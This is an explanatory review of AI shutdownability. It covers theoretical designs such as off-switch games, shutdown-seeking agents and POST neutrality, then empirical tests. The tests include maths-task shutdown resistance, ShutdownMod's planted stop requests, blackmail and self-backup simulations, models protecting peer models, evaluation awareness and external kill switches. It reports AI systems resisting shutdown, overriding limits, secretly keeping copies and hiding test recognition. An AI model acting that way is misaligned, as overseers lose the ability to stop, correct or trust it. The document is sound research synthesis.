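If the agent always asks before deleting, a user who wants the files always refuses, because deletion is worth −4.5 on average and the user can't see whether there is a backup. The average result is 2.5. If the agent asks only when there is no backup and deletes without asking when there is one, the average rises to 2.75. The agent and the user want the same thing, yet the best plan for both has the agent sometimes delete files without asking.

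The agent could avoid this by mentioning the backup. But Garber and colleagues found that allowing limited communication can make the agent defer less often under the best joint plan. This matters for agents that read thousands of files for someone who reads a summary.

### Defining control by its results

The off-switch game describes what goes on inside an agent, which is hard to check in a trained system. Carey and Everitt instead define control by what the agent and the person do. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer a user away from ending the conversation, or open a new window after the user closes the first.

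One proposal combines three conditions. An agent is *obedient* if it always shuts down properly on request, along with any agents it has created. It ensures *vigilance* if the person asks for shutdown whenever the information available to them implies that letting it continue would be worse. It is *cautious* if people could shut it down at any time and expect to be no worse off than some neutral level, set at zero. Caution excludes an agent that obeys every shutdown request but has made itself so indispensable that nobody dares to shut it down.

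An agent that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*, and it provably does no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and the caution condition requires that always stopping have an average value of zero or more.

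The proof depends on the person as much as on the agent. Wiener's factory owner was not vigilant, so an obedient factory didn't help him. The definition also allows some manipulation if enough benefit comes with it. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating a user into giving it more computing power. As of 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that gave a system an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

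### Making shutdown the goal

Another group of designs drops the third requirement and gives the agent the goal of being switched off. Gunter and colleagues describe an early model by Martin, Everitt and Hutter in which being off has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) that people could get work out of a shutdown-seeking agent by controlling its access to the shutdown button and offering shutdown in exchange for completed tasks. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea as a safeguard against an AI that turns out to be more capable than its makers expected. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal, if it can't, is to be helpful.

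Conitzer puts the AI inside two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one within the other, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as its makers can build it, and the inner one is deliberately weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. The button could be, for example, a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or that could talk a person into visiting the site, would use that ability to switch itself off. A weaker AI, unable to do either, would have to settle for being helpful.

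Unlike the other designs, this one doesn't need an alert operator. Conitzer points out that approaches based on human control assume people can judge when to stop an AI and will then do it, although they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. An automatic safety valve would help with both Wiener's problem and resistance to shutdown, at least where the danger comes from an AI's growing abilities. It would do little about a weak AI that keeps pursuing its goal after it should have stopped.

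The objections are serious, and Conitzer raises most of them. An AI that wants to be off might do great damage while trying to shut itself down, or start other AIs to make sure it stays off. A language model trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary one. People could also defeat the safeguard by strengthening the inner sandbox each time the AI shut down instead of working. If a society came to depend on an AI that had never managed to escape, its eventual escape could be a disaster.

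### Putting the stop command first

A designer could also keep the normal objective and rank obedience above it. With a single score, a large enough gain in one thing makes up for a loss in another. If the broom loses 100 points for ignoring a stop request, it will still ignore one when finishing the job earns 1,000. *Lexical priority* removes this trade-off by giving the agent separate scores for obedience and the task. The agent looks at the task score only when two options tie on obedience.

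Mathematicians call utilities of this kind non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to any amount of the greater one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that safe agents need such utilities, together with uncertainty about what people want and preferences that leave some options unranked.

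Exact ties are rare when an agent compares probabilities. If inspecting its wiring raised the broom's chance of obeying a future request from 99.99% to 99.991%, it would choose the inspection over filling any number of cauldrons, and then choose the next inspection for the same reason. Soares and colleagues warn about an agent that spends its resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked, much like Bostrom's agent that never stops counting its ten paperclips. A designer could treat tiny differences as ties, but then many small reductions in the chance of obedience could add up to a large one.

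If a rule gave priority only to shutdown requests already made, the broom would still have a reason to lock Mickey out before he could make one. The top rank must therefore also cover interference with his ability to ask. The designer then has to define interference, and any kind the definition omits falls back to the lower rank.

### No preference between short and long runs

Elliott Thornley tries to avoid defining interference. His theorems about shutdown buttons assume complete preferences, so in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, where a run ends when the agent receives the shutdown signal. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

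Having no preference here means choosing at random. Thornley gives the example of an ice cream customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavor a single number can't represent this pattern, because pistachio's number would have to equal those of both kinds of mint. People often choose this way, though, and Thornley sees no reason why an agent couldn't.

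His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to switch it off. It can allow this or resist, and resisting takes time it could have used to make one paperclip.

| | Total if the run is short | Total if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run is short, and 3 rather than 2 if it is long. Resisting would give up one paperclip at either length to make a long run more likely. Because the agent has no preference between the short and long runs, it allows the shutdown.

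Thornley argues that an agent that picks run lengths at random would not also resist shutdown at random. In realistic situations, he says, a competent agent never treats any run length as impossible, so its options differ only in how likely each length is and how well it does at each length. He proves that POST, together with some conditions he expects competent agents to meet, implies *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to change when it will be shut down. This holds even if the agent's goals are bad, so the design is a fallback for when other training has failed.

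The design permits some resistance to shutdown. A neutral agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes putting several buttons in different places to address this. A neutral agent may also manage the news, as the indifferent agent does, but he argues that it would do so rarely, with the least effort possible, and without trying to hide it.

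He also acknowledges that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it 1% likely. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, which it won't resist, and retrain it to care about breaking the law.

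### Training a neutral agent

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train for POST. The agent faces what looks like the same situation many times. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a run length, so it does best by varying the length. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, it can vary the length only by choosing at random.

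Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on small game-playing agents and two language models. In the games, the agent collected coins on a grid and could step on a button that delayed its shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0 to 1. With two run lengths to choose from, an agent scored 0 if it always chose the same one and 1 if it chose each half the time. They defined usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collected, given the length of its run. On new grids, agents trained with two common algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way, which surprised the researchers. Random choices may have kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

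The language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options: the best and worst short run and the best and worst long run. Before training, the probability of choosing a long run was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, both probabilities were close to 50% on kinds of tasks the models hadn't trained on, and the models almost never chose the worst options.

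Cullen and colleagues then used 500 prompts that resembled the paperclip example. One option made longer runs more likely. It raised the expected score but lowered the score at every run length.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

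The models had not trained on choices between probabilities, so the change supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads to neutrality. But a model that resists with a probability of 30% is still far from an agent that never interferes. The training also affected some choices that it should have left alone. Llama became less likely to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. The test is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave hours into a real task, because the models were answering multiple-choice questions and the researchers read off the probability of each answer.

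### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad argues that this design imposes a high *safety tax*, meaning the usefulness or money given up to make a system safer. He considers a grid with two coins, where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If it can reach only one coin in the shorter runs, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2.

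Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects everything available in the time it has. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad can make the neutral agent's loss in coins as large as he likes by putting more coins within reach of the longer run. But if the neutral agent chooses between two lengths equally often, it still gets at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent.

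Cullen and colleagues agree that the total number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent that maximised the total would have to prefer longer runs, and such agents may resist shutdown. They plan to test whether neutral agents are useful in the everyday sense.

Thornley had addressed parts of the objection before Thorstad raised it. On his account, the agent chooses randomly only in training, in simple worlds where it knows how long each run will be. In use, where every length is possible, a neutral agent acts like someone certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person still saves and invests. A neutral robot would also wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road. Only the shutdown signal counts as shutdown, so the robot is protecting its work within a run of a given length, which neutrality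 permits.

This answer removes the coin tosses but only part of the loss of usefulness. If stepping on the button took a little time and made a longer run likely rather than certain, the neutral agent would never step on it, however many coins the longer run offered. In the example of working and stealing, which has the same structure, the agent gives up about $97 of an expected $100. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the design, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about that. A company could reduce the loss by letting people, rather than the agent, decide when to extend a run.

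### What developers could use now

According to Cullen and colleagues, only three proposals for shutdownable agents have experimental support: safe interruptibility, Thornley's design, and a method by Hudson (2025). Hudson's method trains an agent to act as if it could refuse shutdown requests without losing anything, and then to accept them when they come. Many of the other proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents.

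Utility indifference requires a utility function that a designer can edit, but a language model has no such function, only tendencies left by training. The off-switch game requires a robot that keeps track of how unsure it is about a person's values. A developer could write Conitzer's two goals into a prompt, but Conitzer warns that a prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's output.

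The most relevant trial tested Thornley's design on two small models answering written questions. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that AI companies could go further by adapting the tasks on which they already train agents. They could add clear ways for an agent to affect the length of its run, such as ending it or asking for more time, and reward the agent for varying that length. The researchers have not yet tried this on agents that browse the web or work in a computer terminal.

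## What tests of AI agents show about stopping on request

Today's commercial AI agents stop on request only as reliably as their ordinary training makes them. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this by interrupting agents mid-task and recording what they do next.

### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the best-known experiment. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the full results in January 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In more than 100,000 trials, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went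 on to answer more problems.

In the study, which Thorstad examines in detail, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions didn't ask them to allow it. Adding that request cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

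Thorstad finds the first set of figures unsurprising. The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. Grok 4's 72% is harder to explain, because by then the researchers had told the model to allow the shutdown.

### Clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that the company's interpretability team ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro after Palisade's first report in 2025. The model had to collect all the problems before submitting any answers, and the shutdown warning arrived with the third problem, so shutting down would waste the work it had done. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately ran the command again. Even looking around first or trying to submit early counted as non-compliance, so the team's non-compliance rates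 are not comparable with Palisade's.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
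| No mention beforehand, but the shutdown request comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. A perfect score doesn't prove the true rate of resistance is zero. If it were 0.3%, about one in 20 batches of 1,000 runs would still show no resistance.

The third set of instructions changed two things at once. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance therefore came from misunderstanding how to comply.

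Palisade also tried clearer instructions and reported in its own follow-up, published at about the same time, that they reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording, which worked every time. The DeepMind team concluded that such large effects of wording are evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, though they leave room for a mild one. The team also warned that its own wording might fail in a modified test. These results are only partly reassuring for a developer, because Palisade's specialists also wrote sensible instructions to allow shutdown, and those did not always work.

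### Competing explanations

Ambiguous instructions explain part of the behaviour. A model told both to solve the problems and to accept shutdown has to decide which instruction matters more, and it may suspect a trick. Gemini mentioned in its written reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it had no advance notice and did not comply. It failed in fewer runs after being told to comply, but it mentioned this possibility in 89% of them. A comment under the DeepMind post compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

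The model may also carry on because shutting down would keep it from finishing its task. This fits the last row of the table, where Gemini complied every time after it had already submitted its answers. Google DeepMind presents its findings as a simpler explanation than a "survival drive". But Mickey's broom has no survival drive either. It disables its switch because it has work left, so an agent that interferes to finish its task is doing what the strong version of the argument predicts.

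Commenters under the post disagreed about this. One argued that the models had recognised shutdown as an obstacle and had merely given more weight to explicit instructions when they received them. Another distinguished resisting shutdown to complete an assigned task from a general tendency to stay on, whatever the task. If a model resists only to complete its task, a developer can counter this by stating that shutdown takes priority. An instruction in a prompt might not override a general tendency acquired in training.

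Training that rewards finishing tasks could produce either tendency. A model that rarely received stop requests in training may have learned little except to continue. The maths experiments can't test this explanation because they changed the models' instructions but not their training. One commenter proposed using further training, rather than a prompt, to give a model the goal that conflicts with shutdown.

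The threat of replacement had no effect on resistance in Gemini, o3 or o4-mini. It should have increased resistance if the models valued their own survival for its own sake, although the threat may not have been convincing.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) separated some of these causes by changing one condition at a time. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In three tasks, the shortcut meant overriding a shutdown or a maintenance pause. In the other four, it meant actions such as taking another team's budget, so the overall rate of taking the shortcut covers more than shutdown resistance.

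The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Stressing that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When policy allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task.

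These results suggest that models break rules mainly when doing so lets them complete the task. A review of the recorded runs found a shortcut aimed at completing the task in 83 cases, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. They repeated the blocked-route condition with the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they gave coding agents a tool for handing a problem to a human.

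### Stop requests placed in recorded work

The maths experiment tests one unusual task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, developed a way to turn almost any recorded piece of agent work into a shutdown test. Elliott Thornley is one of the authors. The method has three steps:

1. Record an agent's work on a task, including its messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the recording at a chosen point.
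3. Add a stop request and ask the model being tested what it does next.

The model can stop, ask to postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check the request's digital signature. Its instructions identify the trusted operator's signature in advance, so it doesn't have to guess whether a request is genuine. Checking is optional. The model fails to comply if it postpones, refuses, or issues another command for the task.

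The researchers wrote six requests. One simply tells the agent to stop now. The others announce an emergency halt by a human overseer, an outage that needs the agent's computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or a nearly exhausted budget. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, inserting each request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

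A third of the recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and a third from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed to comply.

| Model | Software repairs | Command-line tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
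| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The rates are far below those in the first maths experiment, and the best models almost always complied. Qwen's result on software repairs is a poor guide to how it behaves on command-line tasks. The wording of the request also mattered. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain requests to stop now. That figure overstates the problem, because in nearly half of all the non-compliant replies to that request, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

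In all three settings, models complied most often when the request said that the task had been cancelled. This fits the idea that agents resist stopping in order to finish the task, since finishing a cancelled task has no value. The requests also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is correct.

### Genuine and planted requests

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests in which the request arrived as ordinary text. They report that on command-line tasks, Qwen did not comply 47.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% in the main tests. The rate was 29.1% rather than 3.9% for Kimi, and 23.0% rather than 0% for Fable 5.

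Part of this gap comes from the scoring. In the runs without signatures, any reply that didn't choose one of the available responses counted as non-compliance, but in the main tests, empty or malformed replies didn't. The next table applies the stricter rule to both, counting every reply other than a stop as non-compliance. Its last column gives the results of a test of whether agents stop when they shouldn't. The researchers hid an unsigned stop request in a file or query result that the agent would read during its task. A careful agent should ignore such a request, since anyone able to edit the file could have put it there.

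| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

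Six of the seven models still stopped more often when they could check the signature, but DeepSeek stopped less often. A fifth of DeepSeek's replies in the main tests contained no valid decision, so it may have had trouble following the reply format.

Without a signature check, agents that obey genuine stop requests also tend to obey planted ones. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the planted ones. Fable 5 was hard to fool, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. An agent trained to stop whenever any text told it to would be easy to sabotage, so some of what a test records as shutdown resistance is caution that would be useful elsewhere. A reliable way to prove who is asking removes much of the conflict between obeying genuine requests and resisting planted ones.

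Models sometimes didn't comply even after confirming that a request was genuine. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had verified the request's signature. The share was 25.1% for software repairs and 11.4% for command-line tasks.

### The reasons agents gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons in the non-compliant replies. On command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), followed by putting the task first (22.0%). Most of the replies that called the request suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. In the developer sessions, the most common reason was putting the task first (25.8%). For software repairs, the agent gave no reason in about half of the replies and kept working.

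Some models treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On command-line tasks in the runs without signatures, Fable 5 failed to comply with 70% of these budget requests, which included an instruction to terminate immediately.

On software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. A repair is worth nothing until the agent submits it, so a stop just before submission wastes the most work. In the broom example, by contrast, resistance becomes less worthwhile as the job nears its end. In one run, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then asked to postpone it because the fix was finished but not yet submitted. On command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it was less likely to treat late requests as suspicious.

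A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. The tests also replay recordings and block any commands the model issues, so a model choosing to stop in its reply doesn't show that a running agent would have shut down cleanly. A refusal also has no effect by itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, explains that a model's output becomes an action only when the surrounding program executes it.

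ShutdownMod also can't detect an agent that prevents a stop request. If an agent hid a problem from its operator, the operator might never ask it to stop, and the agent would score as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that their agents' goals came from instructions, whereas an agent that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

### Blackmail and protecting other models

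In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional company emails. The emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This result attracted far more attention than the maths problems because the model had threatened someone to avoid being shut down.

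Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail test. They also describe new failures. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but when its operator began winding it down, it wrote, "First, I need to back myself up." It published copies of its memory files and secretly kept one after the operator told it to remove them.

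That case looks more like self-preservation than anything in the maths experiments, because the copies did not help fulfil the operator's requests. But it is a single transcript from a search designed to find failures. The scenario also imitated a real incident involving an unusually independent agent, so Gemini may have been playing the part the scenario suggested. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates in their simulations to rank models, because they adjusted the scenarios to particular models as they searched.

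A team from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown, as Kahn (2026) reports for Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The team gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work, where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to do the task.

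A drive to finish tasks can't easily explain this, because protecting the other model meant doing the assigned job badly. The researchers suggest the behavior could come from role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, or a real motive to preserve models, but they don't know which. The presence of another model also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about another model and in 1% when it didn't.

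Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind researchers, in a March 2026 study, traced many earlier findings of this kind to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without that language, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this weakens the evidence from safety tests, and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified tests 72% of the time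 and mentioned this in 11% of interactions.

Reading a model's messages for signs of suspicion will therefore miss most cases. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers instead suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. The model never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, but it did in about 7% of runs with those representations suppressed, so its earlier restraint had depended partly on recognising the test. Interfering with a model's internals can have other effects, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often it would resort to blackmail in real use.

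Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Gemini's reasoning that the shutdown warning might be a puzzle seems to have made it more likely to look for a way around the shutdown. Correcting for test recognition could therefore raise or lower the measured rate of resistance, depending on the test.

Recorded work from real developers should be harder to recognise as a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Before the stop request appeared, the average was 0.43 for developer sessions, 0.92 for software repairs and 0.97 for command-line tasks. The request raised the average for developer sessions to 0.79, but the same models gave an average of 0.81 to a separate collection of transcripts from real use. By this measure, the developer sessions looked no more like a test than ordinary work does. These estimates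 come from outside judges, and the models being tested may have detected other clues.

Developers now examine the problem in their own releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and respects warnings. It also covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will test or grade it, in evaluations and training. A warning isn't the same as a stop request, but a model may have to give up a way of finishing its task to comply with either.

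### Ordinary tasks and catastrophes

Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that the maths experiment is good evidence of whether an AI would resist shutdown when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. Nothing in the experiment threatened significant harm. It was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. And in DeepMind's version, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance.

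Later work has weakened the middle two reasons. ShutdownMod used 150 recordings and still found some non-compliance. Grok 4.6 was among the models that complied most often, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi complied less often, so the problem isn't limited to one company. Clear instructions remain a good but incomplete remedy, since some agents carried on after confirming that a plain request to stop was genuine.

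His point about harm still stands, because continuing in these tests usually did no worse than annoy a user or waste some computing. A model that ignores a request to stop fixing a bug might well obey one that warned of a disaster, but the tests provide no direct evidence either way. They also provide little evidence about an agent with harmful goals of its own, the case that most worries people who expect a catastrophe.

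These experiments give little support to the weak version of the argument, that an agent won't stop by itself, because someone always asks the agent to stop. Chen and colleagues' coding agents are better evidence for it, since they kept working long after they could have known they were stuck. The experiments with stop requests support a limited form of the strong version. Some agents continue or interfere with shutdown so that they can finish an assigned task, and they do this more when the task is incomplete and the instructions don't rank shutdown above it. There is little sign of a general drive to stay on, apart from a few simulations with several possible explanations.

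The results also give no single compliance rate that a buyer or regulator could rely on. In one of Biyani and colleagues' smaller tests, 19 models received a plain, unsigned request to stop while repairing software. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 complied every time, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, failed to comply in 44% of cases.

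## Stopping a running system from outside

People can halt an agent without its cooperation, which tests have found to be unreliable. They can stop the software that carries out the model's requests, cancel its passwords or cut its power. But each method reaches only part of a running system, and somebody has to decide in time to use it.

### Where people can halt an agent

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which people can interrupt an AI system, from its hardware to the networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control at that level but may not be the system's developer or owner. *The Law of Stop* gives a similar list and adds what can keep running after a halt at each point. The table draws on both.

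| Where | Who usually controls it | How quickly it acts | What else it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session of the agent's program | The user, or the company deploying the agent | At once | Usually nothing | Other sessions and copies |
| The agent's credentials and tools | The deploying company and the services the agent uses | When each service starts refusing the credential | Other programs that share the credential | The agent, which may try another route |
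| The model service | The company running the model | At once for new requests | Other customers' work, if the company can't single out the agent | The agent's program, and instructions already sent |
| The network | The deploying company or a network operator | At once on the blocked connection | Other traffic on that connection | Work inside the machine |
| The cloud account | The account holder or the cloud company | Usually within minutes | Everything else in the account | Copies in other accounts |
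| The chip | Its owner, or a licensing body under some proposals | At once if unplugged, or when a licence runs out | Every job on the chip | The same model on other chips |
| The data centre | Its operator or the electricity supplier | At once, unless backup power takes over | Every customer in the building | Copies in other data centres |

The cuts get broader further down the table, but Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level allows both narrow and broad ones. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Broader cuts usually cause more disruption. To choose well, whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls the point where the cut would be made and how to reach them, and how to check that the stop worked.

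Some companies sell tools for narrower shutdowns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for credentials the tool manages, but an agent may find others that somebody has left exposed.

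Typing "stop" is the easiest method, but it works only if the agent's program delivers the message and the model acts on it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X in February 2026 how this failed with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent. She had told it to confirm with her before acting on her email, but it began deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped it there, which didn't depend on the agent responding to a message. She believed the agent had lost her original instruction when its software condensed a long history to save space.

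An agent can also obey a shutdown order from someone with no authority to give it. *The Law of Stop* cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because it was told to by a stranger, who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. A signature check like the one in ShutdownMod could prevent this, but it should run outside the agent.

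### An order about some users that stopped everyone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from all its customers within hours. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Three days earlier, it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality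 in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and access through outside cloud platforms was to follow. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

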